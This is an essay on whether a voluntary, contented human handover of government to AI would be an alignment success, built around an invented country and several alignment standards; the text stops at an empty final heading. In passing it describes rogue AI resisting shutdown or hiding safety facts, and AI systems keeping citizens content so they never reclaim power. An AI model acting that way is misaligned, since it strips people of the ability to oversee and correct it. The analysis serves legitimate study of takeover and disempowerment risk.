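# Would a comfortable, voluntary human withdrawal be a success or a failure of AI alignment?

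## A future in which people are content and no longer in control

In a voluntary human withdrawal, people would hand the running of their society to artificial intelligence (AI) systems without being forced to, live comfortably, and not want control back. People who work on AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, disagree about whether this future would be a success for their field or one of the failures it exists to prevent.

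*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's capacity to run their own lives, traces the theme of humans losing control to machines to Samuel Butler, who speculated in 1863 that machines would come to dominate humans as humans dominate animals. It follows the theme through *The Machine Stops* and the film *WALL-E*. Butler imagined machines seizing control, but the passengers in *WALL-E* lie back in floating chairs while machines run the ship, and hardly any of them complain, which is much closer to voluntary withdrawal. Some treat the idea as a warning, but a 2026 essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, argues in favour of handing the future to AI systems that reason well about what is good.

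### What withdrawal is and is not

Withdrawal here means the outcome in which people no longer make the decisions that steer their society, and do not mind. The handover (many authors write "handoff") is the transfer of those decisions to AI systems.

A voluntary withdrawal differs from a violent AI takeover. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an AI system rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown or hiding facts relevant to safety. He defines a loss of control as a scenario in which rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Voluntary transfers of power don't count, even if AI systems come to run the companies, the courts and the armies, so long as nobody manipulated or coerced the people who gave the power away, though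 he adds that such transfers can still be bad. He also thinks that writers on alignment have too often conflated keeping AI systems from grabbing power with making sure that things go well once they hold it. The two problems are connected, because systems that already run the police need little force to take whatever power remains.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humans may stay numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. A withdrawal is not extinction, since everyone is alive, but it resembles permanent disempowerment. By this definition, it qualifies only if people have also permanently lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. A society that has left its decisions to AI for decades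 may still be able to reclaim them, so the length of a withdrawal is weak evidence that it is permanent.

Withdrawal is harder to distinguish from ordinary delegation. Someone who hires a lawyer also lets another party make decisions, often because the lawyer makes them better. But the client chose the aim, can dismiss the lawyer, and goes on running the rest of her life. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people usually keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and the delegate's authority when they delegate, and that delegation becomes a problem when those ways disappear.

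People can keep formal authority without keeping control. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, describes a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the Vizier's mind. Kokotajlo calls this handing off decisions, and distinguishes it from handing off trust, which means putting AI systems in a position where they could ruin you if they chose to. One reader objected that trust in this sense is already everywhere. A company's employees could destroy it tomorrow if they all agreed to, yet it would be odd to conclude that the shareholders have handed anything off. This is a good objection to using trust to define a handoff, but it doesn't undermine the test of whose mind best predicts what the kingdom will do. That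 test also suits withdrawal better, because withdrawal concerns who actually makes the decisions rather than who could win a revolt.

### Personal agency and collective control

"Losing control" can mean losing personal agency or losing collective control. Personal agency is the ability to form aims, choose among real options and act on the choice in one's own life. Collective control is the ability of people together to set and change the direction of their society. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity that "lets us set and pursue every other value that we care about". That description could apply to either, and people can have one without the other.

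*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes two ways of losing power. Incapacitation happens when people lose the power to build good day-to-day lives by getting food and shelter, forming social ties and spending their time meaningfully. Disenfranchisement happens when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A carpenter in a country that AI systems govern could still choose her trade, friends and town, and so be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Disenfranchisement also depends on scale. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, and he allows that some people would not call this disempowerment.

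In the reverse case, which exists today, people give up some personal agency but keep whatever collective control they had. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, documents assistants writing complete scripts for value-laden personal decisions, which users then appeared to follow word for word. Those users may still live in countries whose parliaments are entirely human.

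Definitions in the field often combine losing control with feeling disempowered. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, treats "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a single risk, in which delegating to AI may leave people feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or mentally enfeebled. Content citizens do not feel disempowered, so anyone who watched only for that feeling would miss their withdrawal.

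### The example country

People who argue about withdrawal can easily end up discussing different things, because each side can imagine a nicer or nastier version of it. A specific example prevents some of that. The country below and all its numbers are invented.

| Point in time | Fact |
|---|---|
| Year 0 | Ten million people vote on giving budgets, courts and defence to AI systems: 80% for, 20% against |
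| After the vote | Mean life satisfaction rises from 7.0 to 8.2 out of 10 |
| Year 20 | The right to reverse the vote lapses |
| Year 40 | 95% of people say they are content |
| Year 40 | 60% of those alive were too young to vote in year 0, or unborn |

The AI systems have not gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense. They hold what the voters gave them.

Eight million people voted for the handover and two million voted against it. By year 40, the people who had a vote make up only 40% of the population. If supporters and opponents died at the same rate, only 32% of the people living under the arrangement voted for it. Contentment is so widespread that at least 55% of the population must be content people who had no vote in year 0. Because the voting age is 18, nobody under 38 in year 40 was an adult before the right of reversal lapsed.

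Whether the AI systems dominate these people depends on whether their power is legitimate, since Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over others. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen to show that power over others can be harmless. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the team's consent and for its benefit, so it would be strange to say that the coach disempowers the players. The eight million who agreed seem to be in a similar position. But the other two million never agreed, and most of the people alive in year 40 were not part of the group when it agreed. Bales also suggests that legitimacy may depend on whether those who hold power could use it against the interests of the people under it. If so, forty years of good behaviour would not be enough to show that the AI systems' power is legitimate.

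Writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps without seizing power, usually treat it as a catastrophe for humanity. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that almost everyone already lives at the mercy of decisions made elsewhere, so the change might make little difference to most lives. The example partly supports this, since each citizen had one vote in ten million and lost almost no influence by giving it up. But once everyone has done so, the citizens have lost collective control. The argument will therefore persuade mainly those who value control as a personal possession, and will be less convincing to someone who thinks a people can lose something that no member held alone.

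*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which humans stay wealthy but lose their say over the economy, and calls this an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never falls below today's level. The paper's scenario is darker than the example in one respect, because its economy drifts towards ends that mean nothing to humans. In the example, judging by the satisfaction figures, the AI systems still seem to serve the citizens.

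The table records only that a legal right lapsed in year 20, which is weaker than the permanent loss that Sienicki and Sienicki have in mind. AI systems might hand decisions back of their own accord, and *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* treats this as likely enough that people should keep their decision-making institutions in the meantime. The example leaves open the important question of whether anyone in the country could still draft a budget or try a case in year 40.

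### Contentment and welfare

Contentment is a person's felt or stated satisfaction with life, whatever its cause. The 8.2 and the 95% both measure contentment. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, many psychologists who study happiness through self-reports seem to assume that a life goes well to the extent that the person is content with it. Philosophers dispute this, and usually sort accounts of welfare into three families.

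Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. J. S. Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of simple animal pleasure. If only duration and intensity count, the faint pleasures of a sufficiently long-lived oyster would be better than eighty years of rich human life. The most famous objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experience they want, without contact with reality. A hedonist will lean towards approving of the example country, but the 8.2 is imperfect evidence for that judgment, because people can rate their lives highly on reflection and still feel little pleasure from day to day.

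Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, not when she merely believes she has. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines strongly wanting not to be deceived. If others deceive him, this desire is unfulfilled and his life goes worse, even if he never finds out. On the version Parfit calls the Success Theory, only desires about one's own life count. Otherwise, a stranger's recovery from illness would make your life go better if you had hoped for it, even if you never heard about it. In the example country, a citizen's wish that her country govern itself may not be sufficiently about her own life to count, but her wish to be one of the people who govern it clearly is. Parfit also argues that the theory must include the desires a person would have had in the other lives open to her. He might never regret staying at home with *King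 Lear*, but he might never have regretted going to the party either. Which evening was better therefore depends on how glad he would have been of each, not on whether he regrets his choice. Similarly, the 95% may be glad of their lives but might have been gladder of others they could have had.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list of good things includes knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His bad things include being deceived or manipulated, and losing one's liberty or dignity. Some philosophers add autonomy to the list of goods. A list theorist can therefore hold that a perfectly content citizen has lost something, but she must say which item it is, since a citizen may have lost her part in government while keeping her liberty to live as she likes. Critics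 call such theories élitist because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. One reply is a hybrid view on which a listed good benefits a person only if she also wants or enjoys it. On that view, self-government would not benefit citizens who are indifferent to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, so someone can hold an élitist view of the good life and still oppose forcing it on anyone.

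### Why agreement on the facts does not settle the case

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want or intend, although writers disagree about whose wants count and when. In the example country, the systems do what a large majority asked for, and nearly everyone is pleased with the result. Some people could call this successful alignment, while others could accept every row of the table and still object that alignment was supposed to keep humans in charge of their future.

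More data about the country would not settle the disagreement between these two. They may disagree about whether contentment is the right thing to measure, whether a vote in year 0 binds people born in year 15, or whether collective control has any worth beyond the good government it produces. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that calling a loss of influence an existential catastrophe requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. Carlsmith grants that people should perhaps embrace a wholesale handover in the end and "retire" from their role as agents, but he is aiming for a future in which humans still try to understand and shape their situation, with AI systems as very capable assistants.

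The first step is to define alignment success, because much of the answer depends on that definition. The next is to consider consent, and whether the vote was voluntary in a sense that still matters forty years later. Assessing people's contentment then involves looking at what they choose when researchers offer them an experience machine, how much they will give up to make their own decisions, whether they are content only because they lack other options, and whether the AI systems helped form the preferences those systems now satisfy. The following questions are whether a content person is worse off without agency, and whether better decisions could make up for the loss. The final steps are to consider the AI system's own position when people ask it to take over, and to reach a verdict on the country.

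## Choosing what alignment success means

Writers on alignment have proposed several standards of success, and the example country passes some of them and fails others.

### What the operator wants

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gives the narrowest standard in wide use, under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when A is trying to do what H wants. The definition concerns A's motives, not its knowledge or results. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system can also make moral mistakes under this definition, because Christiano separates getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from working out which thing is right.

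The example country passes because its voters asked AI systems to run budgets, courts and defence, and the systems have apparently been trying to do so ever since. But the systems would be misaligned if they kept people happy only because happy people don't ask for power back, even if every citizen's life were exactly the same.

Intent alignment also requires more than obedience. Christiano expects an aligned system to care about clarifying what H wants, and to decide whether to ask by weighing how much the decision matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. Asking citizens in year 19 whether they still wanted the arrangement would have annoyed them slightly, and few decisions could matter more to them. A system would need a good reason to let the right of reversal lapse without asking.

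A bigger difficulty is that Christiano's definition has one H, and the country has ten million people who disagreed.

### What people prefer

The usual way to deal with disagreement is to add up people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this standard in order to criticise it. Under this standard, an AI system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible, and a system aligned with many people does the same for their aggregate preferences.

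The theoretical support comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, on which a rational agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Suppose also that people share the same beliefs about the world, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's ranking of outcomes must be a weighted sum of the individual rankings:

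U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how highly person i ranks outcome x, and wᵢ is that person's fixed weight. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who might turn out to be anybody should count everybody equally.

With equal weights, the handover passes if the eight million supporters gained more in total than the two million opponents lost. If each supporter gained g and each opponent lost l, this means 8g > 2l, so the handover passes unless each opponent lost at least four times as much as each supporter gained. The vote can't rule that out, because a ballot doesn't record how strongly the voter feels. Current training methods have a similar gap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, usually pooled across many people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this pooling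 is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule based on the order in which people rank options.

By year 40 the margin looks safer, provided that the contented 95% favour AI government. If the other 5% oppose it, they would have to feel more than nineteen times as strongly to outweigh the majority. But people can be content with their lives and still want a vote, so some of the 95% may not favour the arrangement.

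### What people would prefer on reflection

People also want things by mistake. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to the whole of humankind. It is what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had grown up further together. An AI system built on this standard would act on those wishes only where they converge and support one another. Yudkowsky describes three things that weaken an extrapolated wish:

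- Spread is unpredictability. Nobody can say which of several things the person would end up wanting.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

A majority isn't enough for coherence. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. He also wants more agreement before an AI system steers humanity into one narrow future than before it prevents something. He wants the system to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. Later in the same essay, he moves his rules on coherence and influence out of the core of the proposal and treats them as possible features of a pleasant world, because he worries that built-in compromise rules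 would be hard to replace. The rules are better read as a guide to the spirit of the standard than as a finished test.

In that spirit, the example country's withdrawal counts as an alignment failure until someone shows otherwise. The 20% who voted against the handover are twice the size of the minority in Yudkowsky's example, and nobody recorded how firmly either side held its view. The lapse in year 20 is a bigger problem, because it closed off options based on a vote taken two decades earlier. The withdrawal would count as a success if nearly all citizens, after learning much more and debating it with one another, would still choose to give up the right of reversal.

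Yudkowsky hopes that humankind will stay in charge of its own destiny. He cites *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and care nothing for their liberty, as an example of how the future could be lost. But his standard is a procedure that gives his own hopes no extra weight. If people's considered wish was to retire, an AI system following it would let them.

If a voter from year 0 were shown life in year 40 and recoiled, her horror would be weak evidence against the country. Yudkowsky considers a similar test, in which a "Last Judge" inspects the extrapolated outcome and can only approve it or stop it. He warns that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people today, just as most abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage.

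Extrapolating from people whose values have changed raises a deeper problem. Fred corrects a mistake when he learns that box A is empty, but a citizen who has gradually lost interest in politics need not have learned anything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences drift or adapt to circumstances, the new ones are no better informed than the old. An AI system that extrapolated the wishes of the year-0 population might therefore get a different answer from one that started with the people of year 40, many of whom grew up under AI government. Knowing more facts would not show which starting point was right.

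### Standards that people negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment altogether. They reject four assumptions that they find throughout the field.

The first assumption is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising a single measure of preference. They reply that people depart from this model in systematic ways, and often cannot rank two options because the values involved don't share a scale. People also construct their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not the most basic thing to model. The second assumption is that rational agents, including AI systems, must maximise expected utility. They argue that rationality doesn't require this, and that expected utility theory gives no guidance on which preferences are acceptable.

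The other two assumptions are that alignment with one person means matching her preferences and that alignment with a society means maximising its members' combined preferences. The example country meets both standards. Their argument against matching is that preferences change over time and can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Their argument against aggregation is that computing the best outcome for all of humanity would be intractable, and that building one system to try would give enormous power to whoever built it.

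Instead of preferences, they propose norms suited to each AI system's social role, which the people affected should negotiate. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave like a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants, helps her make hard choices without making them for her, and refuses to harm others on her behalf. Preferences still matter as evidence of what people value. Where AI systems hold power over people, the norms should also be legitimate. In more demanding versions of the view, developers must be able to justify those norms to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

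By this standard, a four-to-one majority settles very little, because each of the two million opponents is owed a justification, as is everyone who was too young to vote or not yet born. The handover would meet the standard if none of these people could reasonably reject its terms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow developers to rely on norms that people would hypothetically agree to, so the unborn can be included. But somebody then has to work out what absent people would have accepted, which is much of the difficulty with Yudkowsky's proposal.

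The proposal is more useful for showing what kind of request the voters made. They asked assistants to become a government, and the norms of a good assistant don't cover governing. Citizens would have to negotiate new norms for that role and revise them as circumstances changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues insist that collective endorsement needs social and political institutions through which people can form a "we". If those institutions disappeared along with the country's parliament, people in year 40 have no way to renegotiate, however reasonable the original terms were.

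### Better lives and continued control

On a welfare standard, the handover succeeds if people's lives go better than they would have without it. The rise in life satisfaction from 7.0 to 8.2 is evidence for this, but it compares the country with its own past rather than with how it would have fared had humans kept governing. If a neighbouring country kept its parliament, used the same AI systems as advisers and reached 8.5, the handover would look like a mistake even to someone who cared only about satisfaction. And if governing oneself is part of a good life, the handover could fail the welfare standard even on the existing data.

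Satisfaction surveys can also miss people's moral and social concerns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from all-things-considered preferences, which include those concerns. They distinguish both from the preferences a particular method elicits. In their example, most users say they would enjoy an AI model that can generate copyrighted stories. Those answers may indicate users' immediate welfare fairly well, but they don't settle whether anyone should build the model. Similarly, a citizen may truthfully rate her life at 8.2 and still think that her country ought to govern itself, but the welfare standard includes only her rating.

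That opinion matters more if success means that humans stay in control. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the newsletter Working Through AI, distinguishes three kinds of target for an AI system. A static target, such as a finished theory of human values, is fixed once. A semi-static target is a fixed procedure by which the system works out its own goals, such as coherent extrapolated volition. The essay favours the third kind, a fully dynamic target, in which humans permanently keep the power to change the AI's goals, even when the AI is strongly convinced that they are making a mistake.

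The essay illustrates this with Alice, who runs a company whose AI systems do work she can't comprehend. Each night, her AI assistant Bob turns their research into explanations she can act on. She understands only the parts that affect people, but she can still redirect the company. Alice could neglect her job for a long time without anything going wrong, but if everyone in her position did the same, the system would eventually fail.

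The example country fails this standard because in year 20 its citizens lost the right to redirect the systems. It would pass if they could still take decisions back in practice. But the case of Alice suggests that a legal power to do so may be of little use after forty years of disuse.

The essay argues for permanent control partly as a precaution. Human values are vague and changeable, so people should keep the ability to correct course, and they can still adopt an excellent static solution if they ever find one. A supporter of the handover could say that the voters did exactly this in year 0. An opponent would then have to argue either that they did so too early or that nobody should ever give up control for good. The essay supports the first argument more than the second.

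### Good futures that fall far short

The last standard concerns everything the future could have contained. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development, which can happen without anyone dying.

An existential catastrophe also doesn't require anyone to be unhappy. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the philosopher Toby Ord counts unrecoverable dystopias, civilisations permanently stripped of most value, as one of three main types of existential catastrophe. One kind is the "desired dystopia", which most of the people living in it want. By this standard, the contentment of 95% of the population in year 40 doesn't show that the country avoided catastrophe.

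In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tries to quantify how much value a pleasant future might lack. He separates Surviving, the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if it does. To illustrate, he supposes an 80% chance of surviving and a future that would then be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Raising the chance of surviving to 100% would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the future after survival as good as feasible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much.

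The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. With a 99% chance of survival and a future worth 1% of the best, it is 9,801. MacAskill describes 80% and 10% as close to his own views, but nobody can measure the second figure, and he concedes that improving good futures may be much harder than preventing disasters. His scale for judging futures is the part that applies to the example country. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90%. A "common-sense utopia", much like today's society without its worst flaws, might fall far short of both. A rise from 7.0 to 8.2 therefore shows that life in the country improved, but gives almost no information about how far it remains from the best feasible future.

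This reasoning doesn't automatically favour keeping humans in charge. A parliament could also settle for a common-sense utopia. MacAskill lists permanent disempowerment among the catastrophes that survival has to avoid, yet he and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. These positions are consistent only if disempowerment is catastrophic because of the value it usually destroys. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future also requires a just or legitimate process, and many objections to the handover depend on that question. For now he would aim for "viatopia", a condition in which society can still guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. A permanent human withdrawal would fit that aim badly unless the AI systems could do the guiding.

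Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Levels of Doom*, argues that people talk past each other because "doom" can mean either extinction or disempowerment. Those who expect disempowerment without extinction dismiss arguments about extinction, though many of them would also apply to disempowerment. Because many people already feel powerless and fine, they see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia. Nesov's eutopia, which differs from MacAskill's 90%, requires that humans who want to can grow into far more capable beings, under their own direction and with no hard limit on how much they matter in the long run. A future in which AI systems let some people grow, but only into ornamental roles, would not qualify.

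In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov predicts something close to a comfortable withdrawal. If advanced AI systems care about humanity even slightly, they would probably keep people alive and well, because doing so would take very little of their resources. Humanity would lose nearly everything else, including most of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, and with them the room to grow to the level of the AI systems in charge. One reader replied that this balance is fragile, because AI systems that cared slightly less would let humanity die out and systems that cared slightly more would share real power. The forecast does depend on a small amount of care lasting indefinitely, and Nesov offers plausible sources for that care but doesn't show that it would last.

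A citizen who wants a good life of ordinary length would never notice the missing galaxies, but for someone who values the number and scale of future lives, they are almost everything at stake. It is not yet clear whether the country succeeds by this standard, because the example leaves out what the AI systems are doing with the rest of the future and whether a citizen who wanted to could grow into a role in governing it.

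### One country, seven verdicts

| Standard | What success requires | Verdict on the country | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's intent | The AI systems try to do what the people they serve want | Success | The systems have another aim, and keep people happy as a means to it |
| Present preferences | The systems maximise the satisfaction of everyone's combined preferences | Success | Opponents minded the handover more than four times as strongly as supporters favoured it |
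| Reflective preferences | The systems act on wishes that people would share if they knew more and reflected longer | Failure until shown otherwise | Nearly all citizens would still give up the right of reversal after learning more and debating it |
| Negotiated standards | Nobody affected could reasonably reject the terms | Failure until shown otherwise | Opponents and later generations could not reasonably reject the terms, and can still revise them |
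| Welfare | Lives go better than they would have without the handover | Probable success | People would have fared better with AI advisers, or self-government is part of a good life |
| Continued control | People can always redirect the systems | Failure | Citizens can in practice still take decisions back |
| Lost potential | The future keeps most of the value it could have held | Undecided | It fails if the arrangement is permanent and the systems settle for far less than the best, and succeeds if they keep better futures open |

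The country does well on standards about what people want or how they feel, and badly on standards about what they can still change. The lapse of a legal right in year 20 therefore affects more of the verdicts than the contentment of 95% of the population in year 40. If the citizens had kept a right of reversal that they knew how to use, the country would succeed on the control standard, and the case against it would also be weaker on reflective preferences, negotiated standards and lost potential.

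### Whether alignment should mean only intent

Some readers will object that only the first row of the table is about alignment. On this view, alignment researchers should make AI systems that try to do what people want. If people then want something foolish, the mistake is political, and calling it an alignment failure blames engineers for how people voted.

Christiano gives good reasons for the narrow usage. A broader definition includes many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. But he calls broader definitions defensible, and he had earlier used "the alignment problem" to mean building AI systems that share human values. He mainly wants there to be some term for the narrower problem.

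Carlsmith draws a similar boundary. For him, solving the alignment problem means building superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at almost every cognitive task, and getting its main benefits without rogue AI systems taking over. He doubts that getting those benefits requires "complete alignment", his term for AI systems that fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection. A society could solve the alignment problem as he defines it and still end up with a bad future by giving away too much power.

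The objection is right about the division of labour. A researcher can work on stopping an AI system from deceiving its operators without knowing whether a country should abolish its parliament. But if "aligned" means only this much, the country's AI systems could be aligned without the country being a success. The narrow definition doesn't answer the original question of whether the outcome is good for people and, if it isn't, who should have prevented it.

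Politics cannot settle the whole problem either, because intent is not well defined in a case like this one. Christiano says the phrase "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and that making it precise enough to guide an AI system is part of the alignment problem. In the example country, H could be the majority in year 0, the whole electorate, or the people alive in year 40. Any system that governs for forty years has to act on one of these readings, and its designers will have influenced which one, whether or not they meant to. Nesov adds that aligning superintelligent systems is more about values than intent, since the intentions of weaker and less reliable beings are not a robust guide. MacAskill also wants advanced AI systems to have good, reflective values as well as a willingness to accept correction.

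Alignment researchers can reasonably keep the narrow definition for their technical work, as long as nobody uses it to judge how the country has turned out. The AI systems in year 19 know that the right of reversal will lapse within a year and that many citizens have never had a vote on it. Even under the narrow definition, if the systems are trying to do what people want, they have to decide whether to ask those citizens.

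## Checking whether the handover was voluntary

Nobody forced the eight million supporters to vote for the handover, but that alone doesn't make their consent valid. People can freely agree to something they don't understand, or agree because someone arranged the choice to get that result. Doctors and courts usually check that a person knows what she is agreeing to, can weigh it up, has a tolerable alternative, and hasn't been manipulated. A society can hold an orderly vote and still fall short on any of these.

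### What the voters knew and who framed the choice

In *On Liberty* (1859), J. S. Mill imagines someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, because he wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Voters who hadn't heard that the right of reversal would lapse in year 20 were in a similar position. Some of them may have wanted a handover only if they could undo it. If more than three million of the eight million supporters (37.5%) felt that way, the permanent version never had a majority. Ignorance on that scale is quite possible, since a voter casting one of ten million ballots has little reason to study the terms.

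Mill also makes an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect. An electorate of sane adults can have a comparable problem, because it needs a press, organised opposition and enough time to argue if it is to weigh a decision. The result of a vote held three weeks after a military scare would mostly reflect voters' fear.

The condition about alternatives is harder to apply, because people can validly consent to something even when the alternative is terrible. A patient who agrees to surgery to avoid dying has consented, but someone who gives a robber his wallet to avoid being shot has not, because the robber created the threat to get the wallet. Similarly, if human government in the example country was failing without interference, people could validly choose AI government as the remedy. Their choice would be worth much less if those who stood to gain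 from it had weakened the old institutions. Average life satisfaction was 7.0 before the vote, so the status quo was tolerable, though voters may have expected it to get worse.

On manipulation, Mill's general rule is that if people may do something, others may advise them to do it. He hesitates over advisers who profit from the advice, such as the keeper of a gambling house, and finds the case for protecting people from them strong. A company hoping to supply the country's AI systems would be such an adviser.

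RAND's researchers describe a subtler influence, which they call agenda control, in which an AI system casts no vote but shapes the options that people see. Suppose an AI system helped to draft the country's ballot, which offered a full handover or none. A ten-year trial might have beaten both options, but every voter could have understood those two perfectly without learning that a third was possible.

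The example includes a ballot, but a real withdrawal might happen without one. RAND's researchers point out that each decision to delegate something to AI may make sense on its own, while thousands or millions of them add up to a change that nobody considered as a whole. If a country drifted into withdrawal this way, people would have consented to many small steps, but it would be hard to find anyone who had consented to the result.

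### When everyone delegates because everyone else does

Competition can make the alternatives to a handover worse without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that let AI systems decide, and countries that rely on humans for defence to fall behind countries that don't.

Suppose the example country and a rival each decide whether to put AI systems in command of their armed forces. Each starts with a payoff of 10. A country that delegates gains 3 because its forces react faster. Its decision also raises the risk of an accidental war, a harm of 4 that the two countries share equally. In the table, the example country's payoff comes first.

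| | Rival keeps human command | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps human command** | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| **Country delegates** | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

If the rival keeps human command, the country gets 11 by delegating and 10 by holding back. If the rival delegates, the country gets 9 by delegating and 8 by holding back. Delegating is better either way, and the rival faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both delegate and get 9, although both would get 10 if neither delegated.

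The payoffs follow a model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), in which firms replace workers with AI. A firm that automates keeps all of the savings, but its former workers spend less, and every firm in the market loses sales. If there are N firms, each automated task saves s and destroys ℓ in demand, and every task is equally easy to automate, then a firm gains by automating whenever s > ℓ/N, while the firms as a group lose whenever s < ℓ. In the table, s is 3, ℓ is 4 and N is 2. With a hundred competitors, each would bear only 0.04 of the 4 units of harm it caused, so it would gain more by automating. The paper shows that firms automate too much even when all of them can foresee the outcome, and that no voluntary agreement between them is self-enforcing. In the table, a treaty that penalized a country by more than 1 for delegating would make human command the better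 choice whatever its rival did. The model concerns jobs, however, and the table assumes that the dangers of AI command spread between countries the way lost sales spread between firms.

People inside the AI industry describe their situation in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their explanation that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This pressure doesn't always prevent a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

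*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. It gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Suppose that a state gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A modest amount of trust would be enough, and inspections could provide it. The paper's conclusion rests on its prediction that even the winner of such a race would risk war and loss of control. The first table is a better model where going first is safe and profitable.

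The type of dilemma may also differ between the three things the country handed over. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes a defence minister whose best outcome is to speed up work on autonomous weapons while the rival state honours a limit. Competition could plausibly push a country into delegating defence. A neighbour with faster courts is much less of a threat, so citizens who delegated their courts probably wanted to.

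A citizen who voted yes because the rival had already delegated made a sensible choice. But her vote shows only that she preferred both countries delegating (9) to the rival delegating alone (8). To find out whether she also preferred it to neither country delegating (10), someone would have had to offer her a treaty with that outcome.

### Who had agreed by year 40

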